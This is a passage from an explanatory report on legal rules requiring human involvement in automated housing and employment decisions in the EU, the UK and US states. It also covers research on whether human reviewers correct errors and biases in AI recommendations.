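Dun & Bradstreet also argued that some of the information was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets. A supplier that refuses to tell an EU landlord anything about its scores therefore puts the landlord in a difficult position. The judgment does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account, and the UK GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful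 information about the logic of automated decisions.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for poorly explaining automated refusals of credit card applications. The software had rejected several customers despite their good credit, and when they asked why, the company did not give them the information the law required. An employer or landlord that automates decisions under a valid exception could make the same mistake if its staff cannot explain the results.

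### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon relax its prohibition. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended to simplify EU digital law. It would change Article 22 in two ways.

The first change would reword Article 22 to say that organisations may make automated decisions under the three exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. This might make little practical difference, since the CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions, but removing the word "right" could influence later judgments.

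The second change matters more to landlords and employers. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The landlord with 40 applicants could no longer be denied the exception merely because an officer had time to read their files. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but most landlords could say this about checking whether someone can pay the rent. For many decisions about tenants and staff, EU law would then be close to UK law, which permits automated decisions with safeguards.

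Trade unions have objected to the wider package. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Turki also notes that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

One concern is the right of access, which Uber drivers have used to obtain data for their legal cases. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse this right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might call it abuse when a dismissed worker requests data as evidence for an employment claim.

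The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious. Its draft mandate of 22 June 2026, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), appears to restore the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. For access requests, it would require the organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention.

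But the same draft's preamble keeps the substance of the Commission's second change, under which a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive. That comparison leaves out the human alternative, which is central to the current guidelines. A preamble is not binding in the way an article is, but courts use it to interpret the law, so the return to the old wording may protect applicants less than it seems to.

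The Council's presidency did not present Article 22 as an important part of the reform. An explanatory note from earlier in June, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists 17 ways the text would simplify the GDPR and cookie rules, and none concerns automated decisions. The note says that simplification should not substantively change the GDPR's core principles.

The governments had planned to agree at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda. Business associations welcomed the delay.

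The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection") that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describe what the governments agreed on personal data, AI training and cookies, but neither mentions automated decisions. The June draft therefore indicates the Council's thinking on Article 22, but the Council may take different wording into negotiations.

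Those negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members remain divided. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie rules in its *Ranking* to see which members wanted to reduce people's privacy. Until a text agreed by Parliament and the Council takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies in full.

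### One refusal under three rules

Suppose a landlord uses the same software to let flats in Dublin and Leeds. A woman applies for one on a Monday evening. The software estimates her income from her bank statements, checks her credit record and gives her a score of 612, below the landlord's minimum of 620. It emails her a refusal two minutes later. The estimate left out the income from her second job because that employer pays her on irregular dates. With that income included, she would have passed. On Wednesday the landlord lets the flat to someone else.

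If the flat is in Dublin, the landlord has probably broken the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that automated processing is allowed only under the three exceptions. No law authorised this refusal. The applicant had to accept automated screening to apply, so any consent was not freely given. With 40 applicants, the landlord would also struggle to show that it could not have used an officer. If the European Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus were already law, the contract exception might well protect the landlord.

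If the flat is in Leeds, an automated refusal can be lawful. The landlord must have a suitable lawful basis, tell the applicant that software made the decision and let her challenge it. Suppose she sends her payslips on Tuesday, and on Thursday an officer reads them, agrees that the software was wrong, corrects her record and invites her to apply for the next flat. The landlord has arguably provided all four safeguards, but she has still lost the first flat because of an error that a person might have noticed.

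If the software takes into account a disability benefit shown on her bank statements, the landlord would need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The refusal would then probably be unlawful in Leeds too.

Suppose the landlord has its own rule that an officer must consider an application before any refusal goes out. The officer notices the irregular payments in the applicant's file and asks about them. The landlord can then offer the applicant the flat before anyone else takes it.

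| | EU law | UK law | The landlord's own ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software refuse her by itself? | Only under one of three exceptions | Usually, with safeguards; seldom if it uses health data | No |
| When must a person consider her case? | Before the refusal, or on request if an exception applies | On request, after the refusal | Before the refusal |
| Must she object for the rule to protect her? | No | Yes, to obtain a human review | No |
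| Who can enforce it? | Regulators and courts | The ICO and courts | Mainly the landlord's managers |

A landlord's own ban on solely automated decisions adds most in the UK, where it restores the human involvement that the law no longer requires for most decisions. In the EU it largely repeats the legal prohibition, although it can also close the exceptions if it is worded to do so. Housing 21's policy allows automated decisions with explicit consent, so it has the same weakness as the EU's consent exception unless the landlord offers a real alternative.

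A landlord's internal ban is also harder for the applicant to enforce than a law, because she generally cannot ask a regulator to act solely on a breach of internal policy. But if the landlord's privacy notice promised that a person makes every decision, and software decided her application, the notice misled her. She could complain to the ICO about that, because data protection law requires organisations to be transparent about how they use personal data.

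Most data protection duties remain when a person makes the decision. A landlord still needs a lawful basis for checking an applicant's bank statements and a special ground for using any health data in them. It must collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and give the applicant a copy on request. Scoring the applicant with software is still profiling even if an officer considers the score carefully, and the landlord may still have to assess the risks before using the software.

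However, she may lose some rights when an officer is meaningfully involved. Article 22C no longer applies, so she cannot use it to demand a second review or contest the result. She may also lose her right to an explanation of the software's logic, as did the Uber driver whom the company had interviewed. In the EU, she might still get an explanation from the screening company under the SCHUFA ruling if the officer relied heavily on its score.

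A landlord can fill this gap by promising applicants reasons and an appeal in the same policy that requires an officer to decide. Otherwise, an applicant refused by a careless officer could have fewer ways to challenge the decision than one refused by the software alone.

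## Employment and housing laws that require a person

Employment and housing laws call for human involvement in three ways. Some require a person to make the decision. Others require a person to oversee the software, though not necessarily to consider each case. The newest American state laws mostly give people a chance to have a human review a decision that went against them. Discrimination and dismissal laws seldom mention software, but they can make a landlord or employer liable whether or not a person took part in the decision.

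### A human being must decide: the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), protects these workers. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being".

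Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions, not even for consent. It protects self-employed people as well as employees. It also explicitly covers suspensions, so a driver need not prove that a brief one had a significant effect.

The directive does not define how much the human must do. Its literal wording would allow an employee to close forty accounts by clicking "confirm" on a list of suspected fraudsters. Courts may well reject that reading, since the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber's two-person reviews to be little more than symbolic even under Article 22.

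The directive requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this work. A manager who gave a reviewer a lower rating for each override would be breaking this rule. However, the protection is for people whose job is oversight and evaluation, so a platform might argue that it doesn't cover an employee who only decides individual suspensions.

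At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists this evaluation as one way the directive goes further than the EU's AI Act.

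The directive gives workers a right to reasons even when a person made the decision, because it covers decisions that software takes or supports. The GDPR, as the Amsterdam court read it, does not give them that right when a person decides. If a manager closes a driver's account because of a fraud score, the platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

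The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for reviewing it. A platform must reply to a worker's request for review within two weeks of the request, but it must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of making the decision. If it closes a driver's account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the correction was due by 15 March. If the platform cannot correct the decision, it must offer compensation.

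The directive does nothing for the call-centre worker, who does not work through a platform.

### Four countries out of 27

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries had to bring into force by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating theirs. A Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), points to Lithuania as the fourth.

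France was still drafting its law. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported in November that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline.

The European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive on gig workers' status "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). Human Rights Watch made a similar appeal in *EU* (2026). Countries that adopt it late risk fines. Stawiska adds that unions accuse some governments of planning to weaken existing labour laws, although under its own terms the directive is not a valid reason for reducing workers' protection.

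A courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until Germany has turned it into national law. Until then, she can rely on the GDPR, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August.

### Overseeing the system: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and several concern employment. They include:

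- targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- making decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work
- allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating performance

Software that rates a call-centre worker's calls is therefore on the list even if his employer never lets it dismiss anyone.

Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

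Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Neither article requires a person to consider every case. Under these two articles alone, software could reject 160 of 200 job applicants while a trained recruiter monitored the results and stepped in when something looked wrong. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators did not write a similar rule for dismissals. An employer that relied on monitoring alone would still have to comply with the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions.

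Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore cannot use AI to score how cheerful its staff sound, even if a manager carefully checks the scores.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

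### Which lettings the AI Act covers

Annex III has no category for housing. Two of its other categories include some housing decisions.

One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers AI that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to assess who is eligible for essential public assistance. The Act's preamble gives housing assistance as an example. Another category covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or produces a credit score, unless its purpose is to detect fraud.

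A tenant score based on debts and payment history is probably high-risk under the second category, even though a private landlord does not offer credit. Annex III refers to the evaluation of creditworthiness, whoever uses the result, and the preamble explains that credit scores can determine access to essential services such as housing. The argument for including a private letting is much weaker if the software uses other evidence.

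| Use of AI in the EU | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A city council assesses who is eligible for housing assistance | Yes | It decides access to public assistance |
| A private landlord uses a credit-based tenant score | Probably | It evaluates creditworthiness |
| A private landlord ranks applicants by references and expected length of stay | Probably not | It fits neither category |
| A private landlord sets the priority of repairs | No | It fits neither category |
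| A private landlord flags antisocial behaviour | Probably not | It fits neither category |

The lettings platform in the ICO's guidance would be a borderline case, because payment behaviour is only part of what it analyses.

A provider can claim that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the supplier of a tenant score cannot rely on it. A private landlord outside Annex III has no duty under Articles 14 and 26 to assign anyone to oversee its software, even if the software automatically rejects applicants for homes. In that case, the tenant's main protection is the GDPR.

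### Opting out or appealing in California

No general US federal law requires a person to take part in decisions about tenancies or jobs. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord or employer that rejects someone because of a screening report must tell them which company supplied it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes with that company, but the landlord does not have to reconsider even if the company corrects the report.

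California and Colorado go further from 1 January 2027. Both states' rules cover housing and employment, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*.

California's regulations, made under the state's privacy law, apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business stays outside them if it has enough "human involvement", for which the regulations set a three-part test. The reviewer must:

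1. know how to interpret and use the system's output
2. review and analyse that output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This is close to the ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement. In both places, an organisation whose reviewer meets the test avoids the rules on automated decisions.

A business that does not meet the test must tell people about the technology before or when it collects their data. It must then either let them opt out and use an alternative process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Since the business can choose the appeal option, a landlord may let software refuse applicants and involve a person only for those who appeal.

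Employers do not have to offer even this if they use a tool solely to assess how well a job applicant would perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay, but none covers dismissal.

Many landlords are too small for the regulations to apply. The regulations cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing it. A landlord that charges $2,000 a month per home would need about 1,170 homes to reach the revenue threshold. California's privacy law also exempts many activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, which may exclude much ordinary tenant screening.

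### The "No Robo Bosses" veto

In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output and gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

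The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and the California Labor Federation argued that software should not be able to end someone's livelihood without human oversight. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as too broad and costly. Newsom accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill required even businesses using harmless tools to give notice and restricted employers' use of the technology too broadly. He also wanted to see how well the new privacy regulations worked before adding another law.

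Newsom's objection to the notices was reasonable, because the bill covered tools that only assisted with decisions. His objection to the rule on dismissals is weaker, because the legislature could pass that rule separately. The privacy regulations do not achieve what that rule would, because they allow software to dismiss an employee before a person hears the appeal, and they exclude most small employers.

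### Colorado's right to a human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Act replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect and, according to Goodwin, drops many of that law's procedural duties, such as impact assessments.

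The Act covers software that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job or a residential lease. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, such as by scoring or ranking people. Unlike in California, an organisation cannot avoid the Act simply by having a competent person make the final decision. In an example from draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August, an employer's system does not recommend a software developer for promotion, and two people review its output. The employer must still tell her that it used an automated system and why she was turned down.

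An organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person affected can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for "meaningful human review". The Act requires a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not "default to the system output".

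But the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would presume that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. In one of the draft's examples, software predicts that a low-income tenant is unlikely to pay, and the management company decides not to renew her lease. The software counted violations of her rental agreement but had no record that investigations had cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would not help, because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence she sends.

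In another of the draft's examples, the reviewer has to do much less. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. Such a review is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition. A rental applicant who doesn't know what the software left out might get a similarly superficial check.

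The draft also tries to make reviewers independent. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and automated decision-making technology may not assist with the review. SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, replied that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter, not organisational separation. This is a fair point for a landlord with two employees, but a large company can easily send the file to another team. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

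Delays could undermine the right to a review in lettings. An organisation can take 30 days to notify an applicant and, under the draft, another 45 to complete the review. Even an applicant who asks for a review on the day she is notified may wait 75 days for an answer. The draft would suspend the adverse decision during the review "where possible", but SIFMA argues that the attorney general has no power to require this.

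### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general's revised draft, issued in October, would presume that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, and would remove the incentive for human review.

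However, as Crenshaw acknowledges, an organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had independently considered substantial information. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. It would be a problem mainly for organisations that keep no records.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a refused tenant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, an organisation will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, and complains that this promise is not binding.

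The final rules are due before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the Act. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the suit began as a challenge to the 2024 law, which the attorney general had agreed not to enforce in the meantime. The federal government has also opposed state AI laws. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the Act's starting date.

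Laws in other states mostly address disclosure and discrimination. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to Mills (2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. None of these duties puts a person in charge of the decision.

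### Discrimination by software or by hand

Suppose a letting officer reads every application and refuses everyone with a credit score below 620. If this excludes far more Black applicants than White ones without a good enough reason, the landlord may be liable under US fair housing law, as it might be if software had sent the refusals. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims like the one in Louis v. SafeRent. Colorado's Act explicitly rules out the use of automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim. Under the August draft rules, a meaningful human review does not prevent liability either.

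Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, which argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his case continue because Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The following year she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

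In April 2024 the US housing department, HUD, published guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening. HUD said both landlords and screening companies could be responsible for discrimination. It advised them to use only relevant and accurate records, publish their criteria, and let applicants dispute mistakes or explain their circumstances. HUD withdrew the guidance in September 2025. Earlier that year, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Neither step changed the Fair Housing Act, so tenants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government. Landlords can still follow the advice but should not describe it as HUD's current policy.

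The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination by landlords and employers. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This is true even if nobody intended the harm. For example, if a call-rating tool penalises long calls, a worker whose calls are long because he stammers might have a claim, even if a manager reviewed his ratings and signed the resulting warning. His employer may also have to make a reasonable adjustment, such as disregarding the length of his calls.

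### Dismissals and evictions

Unfair dismissal law in Great Britain comes close to requiring human involvement, though it doesn't mention automation. An employer needs a fair reason for dismissing someone and must act reasonably in relying on it. In misconduct cases, tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated enough.

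The public body Acas publishes a code of practice on disciplinary procedures, including those for poor performance. Under the code, an employer should explain the problem, meet the employee to hear their side and offer an appeal. If the employer unreasonably fails to follow the code, a tribunal can increase the employee's compensation by up to 25%.

A personnel system that dismissed the call-centre worker after three months of low ratings would meet almost none of these expectations, and a manager who signed the dismissal letter without asking about the difficult calls would do little better. Most employees currently need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but this falls to six months on 1 January 2027.

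Most private-sector employees in the US have no equivalent protection. Their employer can dismiss them without a good reason, but not for an unlawful one such as race. California's vetoed bill would therefore have made more difference there than the same rule would in Britain, where an employer that skips the human stages already risks losing in a tribunal.

Evictions in England have a human check at the end, because a landlord generally needs a court order to remove a tenant who will not leave. But if a private tenant owes at least three months' rent both when the landlord gives notice and at the hearing, the judge must generally grant possession, even if the tenant fell behind for sympathetic reasons.

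A person may be more useful before a case reaches court, while the debt is still small enough to repay. Social landlords have to follow a court protocol that says they should contact the tenant, discuss why the arrears arose and try to agree affordable payments before starting a claim. The protocol does not apply to private landlords, so whether a private tenant can discuss a repayment plan with someone before court depends largely on the landlord's own rules.

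## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A landlord or employer that has a person review the software's output assumes two things about that person. She will notice enough of the wrong outputs, and she will correct them without spoiling too many of the right ones. A short formula shows why both matter:

net gain = (e × c) − ((1 − e) × s)

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes worse.

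Suppose a landlord's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but wrongly reverses 45 (5%) of the 900 correct decisions, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. If she wrongly reverses 10% instead, she introduces 90 errors while correcting 60. More accurate software is harder for her to improve on. If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and she still corrects 60% of errors and reverses 5% of correct decisions, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 49.

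An applicant would not weigh all mistakes equally, as the formula does. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without a home, while a wrongful acceptance usually costs the landlord some rent. A landlord could reasonably tolerate several wrongful acceptances to prevent one wrongful refusal, but would still need to know roughly how many of each its reviewers produce.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

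In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite other evidence. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice. For example, a letting agent might refuse a reliable tenant because her score is low. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag. The same agent might accept a forged payslip because no warning appeared.

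Some people make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, for example by trusting the software too much on credit records and too little on references.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they already thought well of AI. Many screening tools probably discourage corrections too, since approving a recommendation takes one click and overriding it means writing a justification.

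### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people correct a racial bias in hiring recommendations. They analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

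Participants did the task once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another was moderately biased, matching the bias the researchers had measured in real language models ranking similar CVs. The third was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias that favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, and others saw the reverse. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

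| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the software's moderate bias almost exactly and reduced its severe bias by only about ten points. They followed the bias whichever direction it ran, so they were not simply using the software to justify a preference they already had. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often shifted their choices toward them.

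This experiment is strong evidence that reviewers pass on a bias, but weaker evidence that they miss errors, because no single recommendation was wrong. The recommended candidates were as good as the other qualified candidates, and participants lost nothing by following the advice. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded trials in which participants chose that candidate, so the experiment could not show whether people would reject a clearly bad recommendation.

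The participants were also not professional recruiters, although those who had hired people before did not behave measurably differently. Even a professional could not have spotted the bias from a single shortlist.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a very different result in a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

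First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The personnel staff had to hire applicants who were good at the sums, and the bankers had to lend to applicants who would repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing only each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

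About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system, which used all six facts and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. They did not follow the fair system more than the generic one. Their results barely improved either:

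| | Sums completed by the person hired | Repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI's own recommendations | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI's own recommendations | 61.2 | 114.9 |

The professionals without AI did no better than chance. The software's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tested it only on applicants from the group that supplied its training data. Even so, the participants gave up most of whatever advantage it had.

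*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The centre's news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly reports that people were just as likely to follow either system, but this is easy to misread because they did not follow either one much.

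The generic system still affected who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those who saw the system's grades favoured men and chose fewer Italians. With the fair system the gender gap disappeared, but German participants continued to prefer Germans. Small effects on each choice add up over more than 11,000 choices. The reviewers lost most of the benefit of the software's accuracy but still adopted some of its bias.

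Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and some participants objected to how the experiment described applicants. Participants also couldn't check anything about an applicant, as a personnel officer could by telephoning a former employer. They could only agree or disagree with the weight the software gave to factors such as age.

That may explain why the two experiments had opposite results. The Americans were short of time and lost nothing by following the advice, while the Europeans had just written down their own preferences and had money at stake, so they had more reason to trust themselves. Neither group had a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

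### Checking a language model against the file

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) was for a time the standard summary of this research. It combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, so few of them provide much evidence about current language models, and later work has produced at least one clearly better result.

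When someone does not respond to a debt collection lawsuit, an American court can rule against them by default, after checking that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year from debt collectors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on the language model GPT-4.1, that reads the documents and reports whether each requirement is met. It supports each answer with quotations from the file, and the reviewer can open the file at the quoted page.

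The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. The assistant would have scored about 93% by itself, slightly below the students who used it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

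Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted a few that students working alone had avoided, but the assistant's correct answers helped them more than these mistakes hurt them. On one requirement, whether the creditor was asking for more than it had originally claimed, students with the assistant were correct 91% of the time and the assistant alone 93%, so the students had evidently rejected some of its correct answers.

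The design helps explain the result. The students were checking facts, such as the date of a last payment, and the assistant showed them where to look in files that averaged 55 pages. Confirming a date on a given page is much quicker than searching for it. The researchers suggest that a similar tool could help court staff check leases and rent records in eviction cases. It may not work as well for checking a prediction that a tenant will stop paying, because no page in the file can confirm that.

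Reviewers in the experiment also had easier conditions than the court's own staff, who have about four minutes for each case. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects serious enough that the court should have rejected them, but it had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers examined. A person had reviewed those files without AI, so human review alone is a low standard if the court is the comparison.

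Other recent results are more mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. People therefore got no reliable help with the questions that most needed human judgement. The paper describes this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on those questions than before.

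### Recruiters at work

Most research on human oversight uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Two studies of recruitment are closer to ordinary work, but neither directly tests whether recruiters catch errors.

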